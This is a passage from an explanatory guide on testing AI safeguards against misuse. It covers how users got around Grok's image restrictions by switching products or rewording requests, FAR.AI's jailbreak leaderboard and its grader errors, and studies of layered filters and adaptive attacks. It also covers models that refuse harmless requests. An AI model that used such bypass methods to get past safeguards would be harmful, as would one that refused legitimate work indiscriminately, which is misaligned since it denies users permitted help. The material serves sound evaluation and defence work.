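In early January 2026, users of the social network X were asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of women and sometimes children into sexualised images. By one estimate, Grok was producing about 6,700 such images an hour. X responded by limiting image generation to paying subscribers, but Thubron, in *Grok image generation is now paywalled on X amid AI "undressing" controversy*, reported that anyone could still generate images in the separate Grok app. WIRED reported, in an article reposted by SoylentNews, that a free account it tested got no images from Grok on X but still got them from Grok's app and website. A researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics also told WIRED about making a sexually explicit video with Grok from an unverified account.

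The restriction had gaps within X as well. In an update, Thubron reported that it applied only when users asked for an image in a public reply to Grok. Free users could still edit images on the desktop site, or by long-pressing a picture in the mobile app. A tester who tried only public replies would have seen the restriction work and might have concluded that X had solved the problem. The paywall is supposed to deter abuse by making users identifiable, and it can't do that if they can switch to a free route.

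By 15 January, X had announced a stronger measure that would stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing for anyone, including subscribers. Thubron pointed out in *X blocks Grok from generating revealing images of real people* that The Verge could still get such edits in the UK from free X and Grok accounts, often just by changing the wording. Putting the same filter on every route would fix the missing restriction in the standalone app, but it wouldn't fix this separate weakness, because users could still bypass the filter by rephrasing their requests.

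The January reports confirm that the first restriction applied in one product and not in another, but they don't establish why. Neither X nor xAI had confirmed the change when WIRED published its article, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies left the other product open on purpose.

Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June WIRED found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website. Public guides to getting around the restrictions were also circulating. The presence of the deepfakes on the site doesn't by itself show when users made them or through which product, so an inventory for an image service should list image generation and image hosting separately.

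### A sample inventory of five routes

Suppose the developer in the example now searches for routes that its claim left out. It finds its own programme for vetted biologists and a laboratory assistant that another company has built on the model. It also discovers that the reseller still sells the previous version of the model. The entries below are invented.

| Route | Model | Safeguards | Operated by | User controls | Tested so far |
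|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | Current | Refusal training, safety instructions in the system prompt, input and output filters, account review | Developer | Messages and files | Input filter |
| Programmers' interface | Current | Refusal training, input and output filters, account review | Developer | Messages, files, system prompt and settings | Nothing |
| Cloud reseller | Previous | Refusal training, input filter | Developer (training), reseller (filter) | As above, plus fine-tuning | Nothing |
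| Laboratory assistant | Current | As on the programmers' interface, plus limits on topics | Developer, assistant's maker (topic limits) | Messages, files and laboratory tools | Topic limits |
| Vetted biologists' programme | Current | Refusal training, identity checks, account review, relaxed filters | Developer | As on the programmers' interface | Nothing |

The evaluator should start with routes where a jailbreak could refute the claim. The vetted programme has the loosest filters for the current model, but a jailbreak found there wouldn't refute the claim, which assumes that the attacker has no stolen account with vetted access. That assumption needs checking separately, and a reader who rejects it would want this route tested early.

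The reseller's route looks like the weakest of the other four. It has one filter, which another company runs, and customers may be able to remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning. But the previous model may not know enough to answer the 200 difficult requests in the claim. The evaluator can check this with little effort by giving it the requests with the safeguards off. If it gives usable answers to only 6 of them (3%), this route can't exceed the claim's 5% limit on its own, unless fine-tuning also makes the model more capable. The full test can then wait. If it gives usable answers to 90, the evaluator should attack the reseller's route first.

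The programmers' interface comes next. Attackers can do everything there that they can do in the app, and they can also write the system prompt. If a long series of attacks fails on the interface, that is some evidence about the app, provided both actually use the same filters. Failed attacks on the app don't provide the same evidence about the interface, because the app's safety instructions may have stopped them. Testing the interface also provides evidence about the filters that the laboratory assistant relies on, but the assistant still needs its own test because it lets users supply tools. The app can come last.

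Some evaluators might begin with the app because most people use it, which makes sense when the harm comes from many casual users. Few people who wanted a degrading picture of a classmate would have searched for another product, and experts told WIRED that the paywall on X could immediately reduce the number of such images, even with the other product open. But for biological weapons, a single determined attacker could be enough, and the attacker in the example can spend the first few of their 100 hours comparing routes.

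## Testing safeguards on a single access route

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard tests the same kind of route as the programmers' interface in the example. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues sent the same attacks to the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI (now SpaceXAI) through each company's programmers' interface. Their technical report describes the design in enough detail for readers to work out how each choice affects the result.

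### The requests and the attacks

The test uses 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half state a harmful purpose openly. The other half mention no purpose but ask for technical details that have little or no legitimate use. Answering such a request is much clearer evidence that a model has failed than answering one that could be innocent, which isn't necessarily a failure.

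Two outside specialists rated each of the technical requests. They mostly agreed, but less so in chemistry and explosives, where the same materials and procedures are also used in industry and teaching. FAR.AI therefore also sent the requests without any attack, ten times each. In those two domains, the models treated almost every request as harmful and refused it.

Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks for attacks, most adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 contain the harmful request, 21 add supporting material, 17 change the form in which the request appears, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages. They can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 by hand.

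Sending all 1,500 attacks to four models with all 360 requests would take more than two million runs. FAR.AI instead screened the attacks in three rounds, separately for each model and domain:

1. The tester tries the attack on 8 of the domain's requests and keeps it if it succeeds on at least 4.
2. The tester tries it on 24 different requests and keeps it if it succeeds on at least half.
3. The tester tries it on all 72 requests. It counts as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 54 of them, which is 75%. (Elsewhere, the report sets the bar at more than 75%, which would mean 55.)

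The first round removes most of the useless attacks with little testing, and the last removes those that passed earlier rounds by luck. A good attack can also fail by chance. If requests are independent, an attack that works on 75% of them has about a 3% chance of failing the first round.

### What the counts mean

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks |
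|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |

The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also yielded none. FAR.AI uses the results to estimate the cost of finding a jailbreak, but the counts reflect its observations more directly.

The difference between the two columns shows how much a score depends on the attacker. The red-teamer used the same building blocks as the random search but left out those that rarely work, which alone made a Grok attack about 12 times as likely to be universal. The expert-chosen attacks mostly exploited the same weak spots as the random ones. The success rates of the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini. The red-teamer spread the 500 attacks evenly over the 23 core strategies and didn't tailor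 them to any model, so an expert targeting one model would probably do better.

The totals also don't show differences between domains. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Expert choice found ten in biology for Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5, although Grok 4.5 was as weak as Grok 4.3 or weaker in the other four domains. A developer whose claim concerns only biological weapons should look at the biology result rather than the overall ranking.

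A zero in the table means that no attack reached the 75% bar, but the model may still have given harmful answers. An attack that worked on 40% of a domain's requests would not count as universal, yet it would far exceed the 5% limit in the example's claim. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), says that Fable 5 and Sol "did not fail once", but a count of universal jailbreaks can't show that.

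The zeros also come from a small sample. If 1,000 random draws from a pool contain no success, then at 95% confidence up to 0.3% of the pool could still succeed. In a pool of 100 million combinations, that is up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks, and an attacker needs only one. There may well be none, and the result does show that working attacks are rare enough that an attacker who combines these blocks blindly should expect a long search.

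### A floor for safeguards

The leaderboard accompanies FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet the standard, a developer must deploy safeguards that prevent any known or easily discovered attack of the listed types from reliably getting usable help in the five domains. FAR.AI included only attacks that other developers already resist with publicly described methods, so a developer that fails the standard can't answer that the problem is unsolved.

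Passing is much weaker evidence than failing. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health" and adds that FAR.AI withheld some attacks. A procurement officer can therefore use the standard to rule models out, but it gives little help in choosing between two models that both pass, or in deciding whether either is safe enough.

Rohin Shah, Google DeepMind's director of AGI safety and alignment, responded to Gemini's result by saying that the report is not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security, because jailbreaks differ in severity. FAR.AI agrees that the test isn't comprehensive, but a test doesn't need to be comprehensive to show a failure. Across the two searches, 249 attacks each succeeded on about three quarters or more of the requests in at least one domain. These results are enough to refute a claim that Gemini's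 developer interface resists common attacks, however well Google protects its other products.

Shah's point about severity is stronger. FAR.AI's graders checked whether an answer was specific and on topic, not whether it was correct or would help anyone build a weapon. The staff who checked the graders' work had experience in red teaming but not in the five domains. Timm and colleagues reply that jailbroken answers used to be less accurate than normal ones, but that recent research finds this loss of accuracy is disappearing as models become more capable. Specialists could settle the disagreement by checking a sample of Gemini's answers. FAR.AI gave the affected companies unredacted transcripts, so Google could start with those.

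### What the test leaves out

Each choice that made the four models comparable also narrowed the result.

Every attack was a single user message, sometimes with fixed follow-ups, and the model could only answer in text. It had no files to edit or commands to run. The result therefore doesn't cover coding agents, such as the Qoder tool that FAR.AI later attacked through material in a project. It also doesn't cover the companies' chat apps or cloud resellers, which may have other filters and standing instructions.

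**Static attacks.** FAR.AI excluded every method that repeatedly queries the target and changes the attack based on the answers. It calls these methods "dynamic"; they are the adaptive attacks defined earlier. An attack is static if the attacker doesn't learn from the target's answers, even if a language model rewrites the request once or the tester adds a follow-up message written in advance.

Adaptive search was excluded because it needs many queries for each attack, which is affordable for a handful of requests but not for 1,500 attacks on four models. Timm and colleagues add that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust targets, where static attacks stop making progress. The exclusion therefore matters little for Grok, which had already failed, but a great deal for Fable 5 and Sol. In his talk on earlier models, Davies reported that expert testers had eventually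 jailbroken every frontier system they examined, although the work had become much harder. A developer with a zero on the leaderboard should expect that experts could jailbreak its own service too, until skilled people have spent weeks trying.

Adaptive attackers can also use ordinary conversation, rephrasing after each refusal. Cisco, which sells security products, recommends publishing attack success rates for single messages and for longer conversations side by side. It suggests manually reviewing any model whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points. An evaluator with the budget for only one adaptive test could run it on the model that did best in the static test.

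Many models let the customer choose how long the model reasons before it answers. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, because the model has more chance to detect the attack and a monitor has more text to screen. FAR.AI tested Grok and Gemini at their highest setting, so a low reasoning level can't explain their failures. It first tested Fable 5 and Sol at medium and planned to retest any successful attacks at high.

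This makes the ranking fair to the weaker models, but the zeros may not hold at settings below medium, which customers may choose for faster, cheaper answers. Each reasoning level that a user can select is part of the configuration in the inventory of routes, and the evaluator should test at least the lowest one.

### How grader errors change a score

Developers and testers usually use software to decide which of several hundred thousand answers count as harmful help. The choice of grader can matter more than the choice of attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models and scored the results in three ways. One family of attacks, which involved translation, had a success rate of 96.0% under a grader that only checked for the absence of refusal phrases, but 2.7% under a language model that judged whether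 the answer was specific and convincing. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the harmful request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

FAR.AI's three-part grader is much better than a search for refusal phrases, but it still missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other answers. The effect on a score follows from a short formula. If *t* is the true success rate, *m* the share of successes the grader misses and *f* the share of failures it wrongly flags, then

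observed rate = *t*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *t*)*f*.

With FAR.AI's figures, this becomes 0.023 + 0.741*t*:

| True success rate | Expected observed rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 39.4% |
| 75% | 57.9% |
| 100% | 76.4% |

The score is too high when the true rate is below about 9%, because false alarms then outnumber misses, and too low when the true rate is above that. To correct an observed score, the evaluator subtracts 0.023 and divides the result by 0.741, so an observed 40% corresponds to a true rate of about 51%.

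With the correction, an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach an observed 75% on average. Because of misses, an attack that truly works on 75% of requests would also have about a 21% chance of failing the first round, not 3%. In biology, the grader missed a third of the real jailbreaks, so an attack that worked on every biology request would be expected to score only 67%, below the 75% bar. The absence of universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.5 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. FAR.AI did find ten for Grok 4.3, so the grader can recognise successful attacks in biology, and its miss rate must vary between attacks.

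These error rates may not apply to the full test because of how FAR.AI chose its 600 labelled answers. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini, it took 400, balanced between those the grader had called successes and those it had called failures. By the report's final counts, 58 of the 206 supposed failures (28%) were real jailbreaks. If that share held in a full run where the grader called only 20% of answers successes, the grader would have missed more than half of the real jailbreaks. The jailbreak counts for the two weak models are probably too low, so their safeguards are probably even weaker than those counts suggest.

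The other 200 answers came at random from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and reviewers found no real jailbreak among them. This is reassuring about typical attacks, but a sample of 200 could easily miss a rare attack that works. Because the sample contains no successes, nobody can calculate how often the grader misses them on those models.

Human labels can be wrong too. When the grader and the first labeller disagreed, FAR.AI had a second person label the answer without seeing either verdict. This changed 18 of 84 labels, including all five GPT-5.5 answers that a labeller had first called jailbreaks. But checking only the disagreements left any mistakes shared by the grader and the first labeller uncorrected. Every changed label moved the results in the grader's favour, and the overall miss rate fell from 28.5% to 23.6%.

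Evaluators should consider the number of attempts as carefully as the grader. If an attack has a 1% chance of success each time, independent of earlier attempts, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues asked the older Llama 2 model each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, without using any attack. The stricter grader found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. Some of this may be grader error, because a grader that checks 100 answers has 100 chances to mark a harmless one as harmful. An evaluator who counts retries, as the example's claim requires, should therefore have a person check the answers that decide the result.

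### Why the test needs legitimate requests

Both of FAR.AI's request sets are harmful. A service that blocked every message with an unusual format would get the same zeros as one that recognised the harm in each request. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* shows how large the difference can be. The study sent 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics to four small open-weight models, both in plain text and under an encoding that altered the characters. These are the refusal rates:

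| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama refused encoded harmless requests as often as encoded harmful ones, so its refusals contained no information about harm, even though it looks like the safest model when only the harmful requests are counted. The encoding mostly made Mistral refuse more requests of all kinds, which makes it appear much safer under attack. The study proposes measuring the *harm gap*, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones. Under the encoding, Llama's gap is zero and Qwen's is 61 points.

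An attack of this type usually comes with a template that announces the encoding and asks the model to work with it. The researchers also tested the template with plain text, which helps explain the refusals. By comparing the results, they traced the narrower harm gap to the template on two of the four models and to the altered characters on a third.

These results come from models far smaller than Fable 5 or Sol, and they depend on the encoding. With a different encoding, Llama's gap was 18 points instead of zero. The results show that testing only harmful requests can't rule out indiscriminate refusal by the two leaders on FAR.AI's board, but they are not evidence that those two models refuse indiscriminately. FAR.AI could run the missing comparison by putting harmless questions from the same five domains into its existing attacks.

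A safeguard that recognises only the format of an attack may fail against an attack in a new format. The harmless requests in attack format help the evaluator find this weakness. A developer might still reasonably defend refusing everything in that format, because few honest users write that way, and *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* takes no position on this. These requests don't measure how much the safeguard hinders real users, so testing the limit on blocking working biologists in the example's claim requires a separate set of questions that biologists actually ask.

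Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each of its more than 1,000 adversarial prompts with a corresponding benign one and reports both a risk score and an over-refusal score. Because models are ranked by risk score, one can still come first by refusing too much, but readers can see this from its over-refusal score.

The grader also needs to be tested on harmless requests. In one experiment, an automated jailbreak judge labeled 61% to 70% of answers to plain, harmless questions as successful attacks, though no attack had taken place. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, which describes the experiment, therefore reports refusal rates instead of attack success rates. This test takes little effort, and an evaluator can run it before trusting any grader.

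### A broader benchmark with a narrower target

MLCommons is an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) covers eleven kinds of harm, including hate, defamation, self-harm and violent crime as well as weapons. It reports results for eleven attacks on eight open-weight models, using 264 requests, 24 for each kind of harm. Every test consists of one text message, so the benchmark does not cover longer conversations, images, tools or agents.

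The benchmark covers more kinds of harm than FAR.AI's, but its results are less informative about a hosted service because it tests models that anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. FAR.AI counts attacks that work on most of a domain, whereas Maple and colleagues measure how much worse a model behaves under attack, which they call the Resilience Gap. On average, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

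The 18.65% is an average over all the attacks, including weak ones that a real attacker would drop, so it understates what someone can achieve by choosing well. The gap between the rates of unsafe answers with and without an attack can also mislead, so readers need both rates. A model that goes from 40% without an attack to 42% with one has a gap of 2 points, while a model that goes from 1% to 8% has a gap of 7 points but is still much safer.

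Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without one. Maple and colleagues don't take this as proof of robustness. The models may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or refused because the message looked like a jailbreak, which a test with harmless requests would reveal. Grading errors may also have contributed, since the graders tended to classify safe answers as unsafe. FAR.AI's grader mostly makes the opposite error, so success rates from the two benchmarks can't be compared.

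### Newer models

FAR.AI promises to update the leaderboard as companies release new models, but its July results don't cover Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. Other public rankings suggest that results can change quickly from one version to the next. F5 Labs, part of a company that sells security products, gave Grok 4.5 the lowest security score on its August 2026 index, 45.20, compared with 98.01 for Claude Fable 5, which agrees with FAR.AI's ordering. Grok 4.5 did considerably worse than Grok 4.3, which had scored 70.28 on the same index. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* then put Grok 4.7 in third place, at 93.31. A customer considering Grok 4.7 shouldn't judge it by Grok 4.5's failures, or rely on its better score from F5 Labs, because FAR.AI might not find the same improvement with its own attacks.

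The security firm Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker covers even newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Most of its published figures concern problems other than misuse, such as agents that cheat on tasks or obey malicious instructions hidden in what they read. On misuse, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological harm weaken under sustained pressure. A model with this weakness could still have a zero on FAR.AI's board, where each attack consists of one message and at most a few follow-ups that the tester fixed in advance.

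## Testing several layers of safeguards together

FAR.AI's leaderboard counts attacks that got through all the safeguards on a company's API. Developers often have different evidence, such as separate scores for the model's refusals and for each filter. Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates gives the combined failure rate only if they fail independently, and real safeguards often don't. Under that assumption, two filters that each miss 10% of harmful requests would both miss the same request 1% of the time. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) states the same assumption when it calculates that, if ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time and harm requires all ten to fail at once, the chance of harm is one in ten billion.

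### The joint failure rate

The joint failure rate of several layers is the share of harmful requests that get past all of them. Suppose two layers each miss a share *p* of harmful requests, and the correlation between their misses is *r*. Then

joint failure rate = *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

The term *p*² is the result of simple multiplication. The rest is the extra failure that occurs because the layers tend to miss the same requests. With *p* = 10%:

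| Correlation between misses | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

At a correlation of 1, both layers miss exactly the same requests, so the second adds nothing. At 0.5, more than five times as many requests get through as multiplication predicts. (If the layers miss different shares, *p* and *q*, the rate is *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).)

Two layers can tend to miss the same harmful requests even if they share no code or training data, because some requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose 20% of harmful requests are well disguised, and each filter misses 46% of those and 1% of the rest. Each filter then misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, 4.2% of harmful requests get past both filters, over four times the 1% you would get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

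Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this effect on safeguards that screen the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 test actions that should have been blocked. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same action 1.1% of the time. They both missed 5.2%, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. Pairing one of the judges with a list of fixed text-matching rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Using judges from different companies gave no clear improvement.

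A layer's score when tested alone was a poor predictor of how much it added to the combined safeguards. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule list's misses by a fifth, but they caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. One judge often referred an action to a human instead of blocking it. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a referral counts as stopping the action and 9.8% if it doesn't, so an evaluator needs to know whether anyone reads the referrals before the action goes ahead.

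Despite these results, a rule list may still be an unreliable second layer. The list missed 52.9% of actions involving cloud services, which the original rules didn't cover. On another team's test set, the pairs of rules and judges were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence. The tests also included no attacks adapted to the safeguards, and Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

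### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) tested seven safeguards with adaptive attacks in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*. They found that every pair they could measure tended to fail on the same requests, and suggested that the safeguards inherit a common weakness from the model they all protect. A later version of the work, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026), corrects a flaw that had made some attack runs repeat one another and adds a comparison with the unprotected model. Its results no longer support the explanation that the weakness is inherited from the model.

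The main target in the later version was Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model with weak refusal training. The researchers used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. They sent the harmful requests unchanged, with a fixed string of text added, and as fluent prompts that a search program had revised against each safeguard. In a further test, an attacking language model rewrote each request based on the target's reply.

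They then measured joint failure in three ways. First, they attacked each safeguard separately and compared which requests succeeded. Second, they sent identical prompts to all seven, as happens in a real service. Third, they combined the safeguards into one system and attacked it.

The table shows how often the two adaptive attacks obtained harmful help with one safeguard in place.

| Safeguard | How it works | Search program | Attacker model |
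|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | 72% | 24% |
| Anomaly check | Blocks odd-looking text, without a neural network | 74% | 24% |
| Early probe | Reads activations near the start of the target model | 75% | 21% |
| Middle probe | Reads activations halfway through it | 73% | 21% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds instructions that encourage refusal | 75% | 7% |
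| Altered copies | Runs several altered versions of the request and follows the majority, refusing or answering | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | Screens requests and answers with a separate model | 3% | 19% |

The guard model cut the search program's success from 74% to 3%. Running altered copies helped a little, and the other safeguards made almost no difference. Such results depend heavily on the attack. For example, the likelihood filter blocked every request that carried the fixed string but none of the fluent prompts, so a test with only one of these attacks would have overstated or understated its value.

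The guard model did well against the search program, but the attacker model succeeded against it 19% of the time with only about a thirtieth as many prompts. The attacker model failed the other 81% of the time, as Alotaibi and colleagues point out, but it also failed 78% of the time with no safeguard. The guard model therefore seems to have given little protection here, although the comparison isn't exact because the attacker model ran separately against each safeguard. The refusal prompt, which had done nothing against the search program, cut the attacker model's success rate from 22% to 7%. An evaluator who used only the search program would have kept the guard model and dropped the refusal prompt, while one who used only the attacker model might have done the opposite.

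The language model that graded the results was trained to refuse harmful material, and it refused to score 240 of 8,003 responses. Most of these refusals came where attacks had worked. A second grader from another developer judged 167 of the 240 responses harmful. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the search program's success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points against most safeguards, and from 74% to 66% against the unprotected model. Its 3% success rate against the guard model would have stayed the same, because the guard model had blocked nearly everything before it reached the grader. The error would therefore have made the guard model's benefit look smaller. Evaluators should count a grader's refusals separately and have a person or another grader score those responses.

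### What the correlations mean

When the search program attacked each safeguard separately, the correlations between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These correlations are only limited evidence of shared blind spots, because some requests were easy to get answered and others hard, whatever safeguard was in place. Even against the unprotected model, two runs of the same attack had an average correlation of 0.62. Differences in difficulty between requests accounted for 71% or 83% of the correlation between safeguards, depending on the method of calculation.

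In the test with identical prompts, neither the likelihood filter nor the early probe blocked any of the 800 prompts, so both passed on the unprotected model's answers. This gave them a correlation of exactly 1, an even more misleading number, since it would normally mean that they share every weakness. Alotaibi and colleagues therefore recommend including the unprotected model in every such comparison.

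A layer can also block many prompts without making the service safer. The researchers repeated the tests on Llama 2, an older model that refuses much more readily. The middle probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but almost all of the 514 would have failed anyway. A developer who reported only that the probe stopped 64% of attacks would greatly overstate what it added.

### Attacking the assembled system

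With all seven safeguards in place, the search program succeeded on about 2% of requests, compared with 3% against the guard model alone, so the other six layers added little or nothing that the test could detect. Without the guard model, the program succeeded on 57% of requests against the remaining six together and 65% against the best of them alone.

The researchers had also predicted the six-layer result from the separate tests, by counting the requests on which the attack had beaten every safeguard individually. The prediction was 47%, ten points too low. Predictions made this way were also too low for all four pairs of safeguards they tested together. With the two probes, for example, the attack had beaten both separately on 67% of requests, but it succeeded on 75% when they were used together. Multiplying the separate success rates gives an even lower prediction, about 55%.

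Alotaibi and colleagues attribute such gaps to interactions between safeguards, but luck in the attack could explain much of the gap for the probes. Suppose two attack runs on the unprotected model each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62. By the formula above, both would succeed on only about 67% of requests. The drop from 74% to 67% would look like the effect of a safeguard, although neither run had one. In the same way, combined layers look stronger when an attack fails by chance in one of several separate tests. The prediction is too optimistic under either explanation, so the assembled system needs its own test.

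Interactions between safeguards are much clearer in the false refusals. The unprotected model refused 8% of the harmless requests, and adding a single safeguard raised this to between 8% and 39%. In total, 60% of the requests were refused by at least one safeguard tested alone, but the assembled system refused 83%, including 23 requests that no single safeguard had refused. Some safeguards change the model's instructions or the user's request, which can change how the model and the other layers respond. The assembled system scored well on security, but hardly anyone could use it, since it also refused 398 of a separate set of 400 harmless requests close to the boundary of what safeguards should block.

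The study used small, old models and single messages, so its percentages don't apply to a large hosted service. The main comparison did hold on Llama 2, where the six layers without the guard model let through 6.3% of requests, more than the predicted 1.3%.

### How filters change jailbreak results

Separate tests can also make a service look weaker than it is. Xin and colleagues tested ten published jailbreak methods on seven models together with six filters, which screened the requests and, in most cases, the answers. They used 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on similar topics. An attack called TAP had a 98% success rate against the open-weight model Mistral-7B without a filter. The table shows how many TAP attempts each filter missed and the filter's false-positive rate on harmless requests.

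| Filter | TAP attempts missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 28% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 8% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 55% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 11% | 12% |
| OpenAI's o3 model | 1% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 2% | 100% |

Model-only tests had therefore overstated how often attacks like this one succeed against a service with a good filter. LlamaGuard removed most of the apparent risk while flagging 6% of harmless requests. PromptGuard's 2% is not evidence of security, because PromptGuard also flagged every harmless request. For the same reason, its detections add no support to the study's headline finding that at least one filter could detect nearly every jailbreak technique. The finding holds without PromptGuard, because the o3 model missed at most 9% of attempts in any combination of attack and model. However, o3 flagged 14% of harmless requests and cost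 about one cent per exchange.

These false-positive rates come from requests on sensitive topics, such as a tutorial on the history of bomb technology. Such requests resemble a working biologist's questions more than ordinary traffic does. None of the six filters stays within the example's 2% limit on them.

The attacks in the main experiment didn't take the filters into account. Xin and colleagues therefore ran a small additional test of TAP against Mistral-7B and OpenAI's moderation service, with these success rates:

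- with no filter, 97.6%
- with the filter, when the attack ignored it, 28.4%
- with the filter, when the attack adapted to it, 88.3%

Testing the model alone overstated the attack success rate by 69 points for an attacker who ignored the filter, but by only 9 points for one who adapted to it. Adapting raised the average number of search rounds only from about two to about three and a half. This is one attack on one weak model with one filter, but it shows why a filter's score against old jailbreaks can't be subtracted from the model's attack success rate. Doing so could understate an adaptive attacker's success by as much as a model-only test overstates the success of an attacker who ignores the filter.

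### Attacks designed for several layers

*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks built against a whole pipeline of safeguards were far more successful than earlier attacks. FAR.AI conducted the study with researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute.

The researchers built the pipeline from open-weight models, which were probably much smaller than those in commercial services. They also lacked the large sets of generated training examples that a company can use to improve its filters. A commercial pipeline could therefore be harder to attack. However, the researchers favoured the defenders by allowing the filters a false-positive rate of 15%, far more than a real service could tolerate. The requests were all in English and mostly about weapons, so results might differ for other languages and harms.

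The attackers' best result also depended on knowing which layer had blocked each attempt. The success rate fell by more than half when the researchers prepared the attack on one system and used it on another that they couldn't observe. Hiding which layer blocked an attempt is therefore worthwhile, but it isn't enough on its own.

McKenzie and colleagues advise developers to make every rejection look alike, with the same format and response time, whichever layer caused it. They also recommend keeping filter models separate from any models the public can obtain, since an attacker could otherwise practise on a copy. They advise evaluators to test layered systems with attacks designed to get past several layers, since older attacks may fail only because they weren't designed to do this.

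### A procedure for evaluators

Luo and Han (2026) offer a useful model for such tests in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. They started with 19 attacks and 15 defences and gave similar attacks the same number of attempts. They dropped defences that made ordinary answers much worse, tested the rest against the strongest attacks, and combined the best ones from each stage of the service. No single defence was always best, but well-chosen combinations greatly improved safety with little loss of quality.

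Luo and Han chose their attacks by how well they worked on models without added defences. A security evaluation should also include some attacks chosen because they work well against the filters. In the study of seven safeguards, Luo and Han's rule would have kept the search program (74% success rate) and dropped the attacker model (22%), even though the attacker model was the one that got past the guard model.

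For the programmers' interface in the example, which has refusal training, an input filter and an output filter, the evaluator could proceed in four steps:

1. Test each layer alone, and run the same attacks with no safeguards for comparison. Repeat some runs to see how much the results vary by chance.
2. Test all the layers together with attackers who adapt to the full set. Do this separately for each route, since a layer may be absent by design or wrongly connected.
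3. Remove one layer at a time and let the attackers adapt again. Reusing prompts from the full test would miss attacks that the removed layer had been stopping.
4. Check what a rejected user can learn about which layer objected.

The evaluator should send the biologists' legitimate requests through every configuration as well. To remove refusal training, the developer has to supply a version of the model that never received it. Suppose the tests give these invented results:

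| Layers in place | Harmful requests answered, out of 200 | Biologists' requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 8 (4%) | 2.5% |
| No input filter | 9 (4.5%) | 1.1% |
| No output filter | 34 (17%) | 2.1% |
| No refusal training | 22 (11%) | 2.2% |

The output filter clearly matters, because removing it lets through 26 more harmful requests. Removing the input filter lets through one more harmful request, which could be chance, and the share of biologists' requests that are blocked falls by more than half. With all three layers, the service blocks more than the 2% of biologists' requests that the claim allows, but it meets both limits in this test once the input filter is removed.

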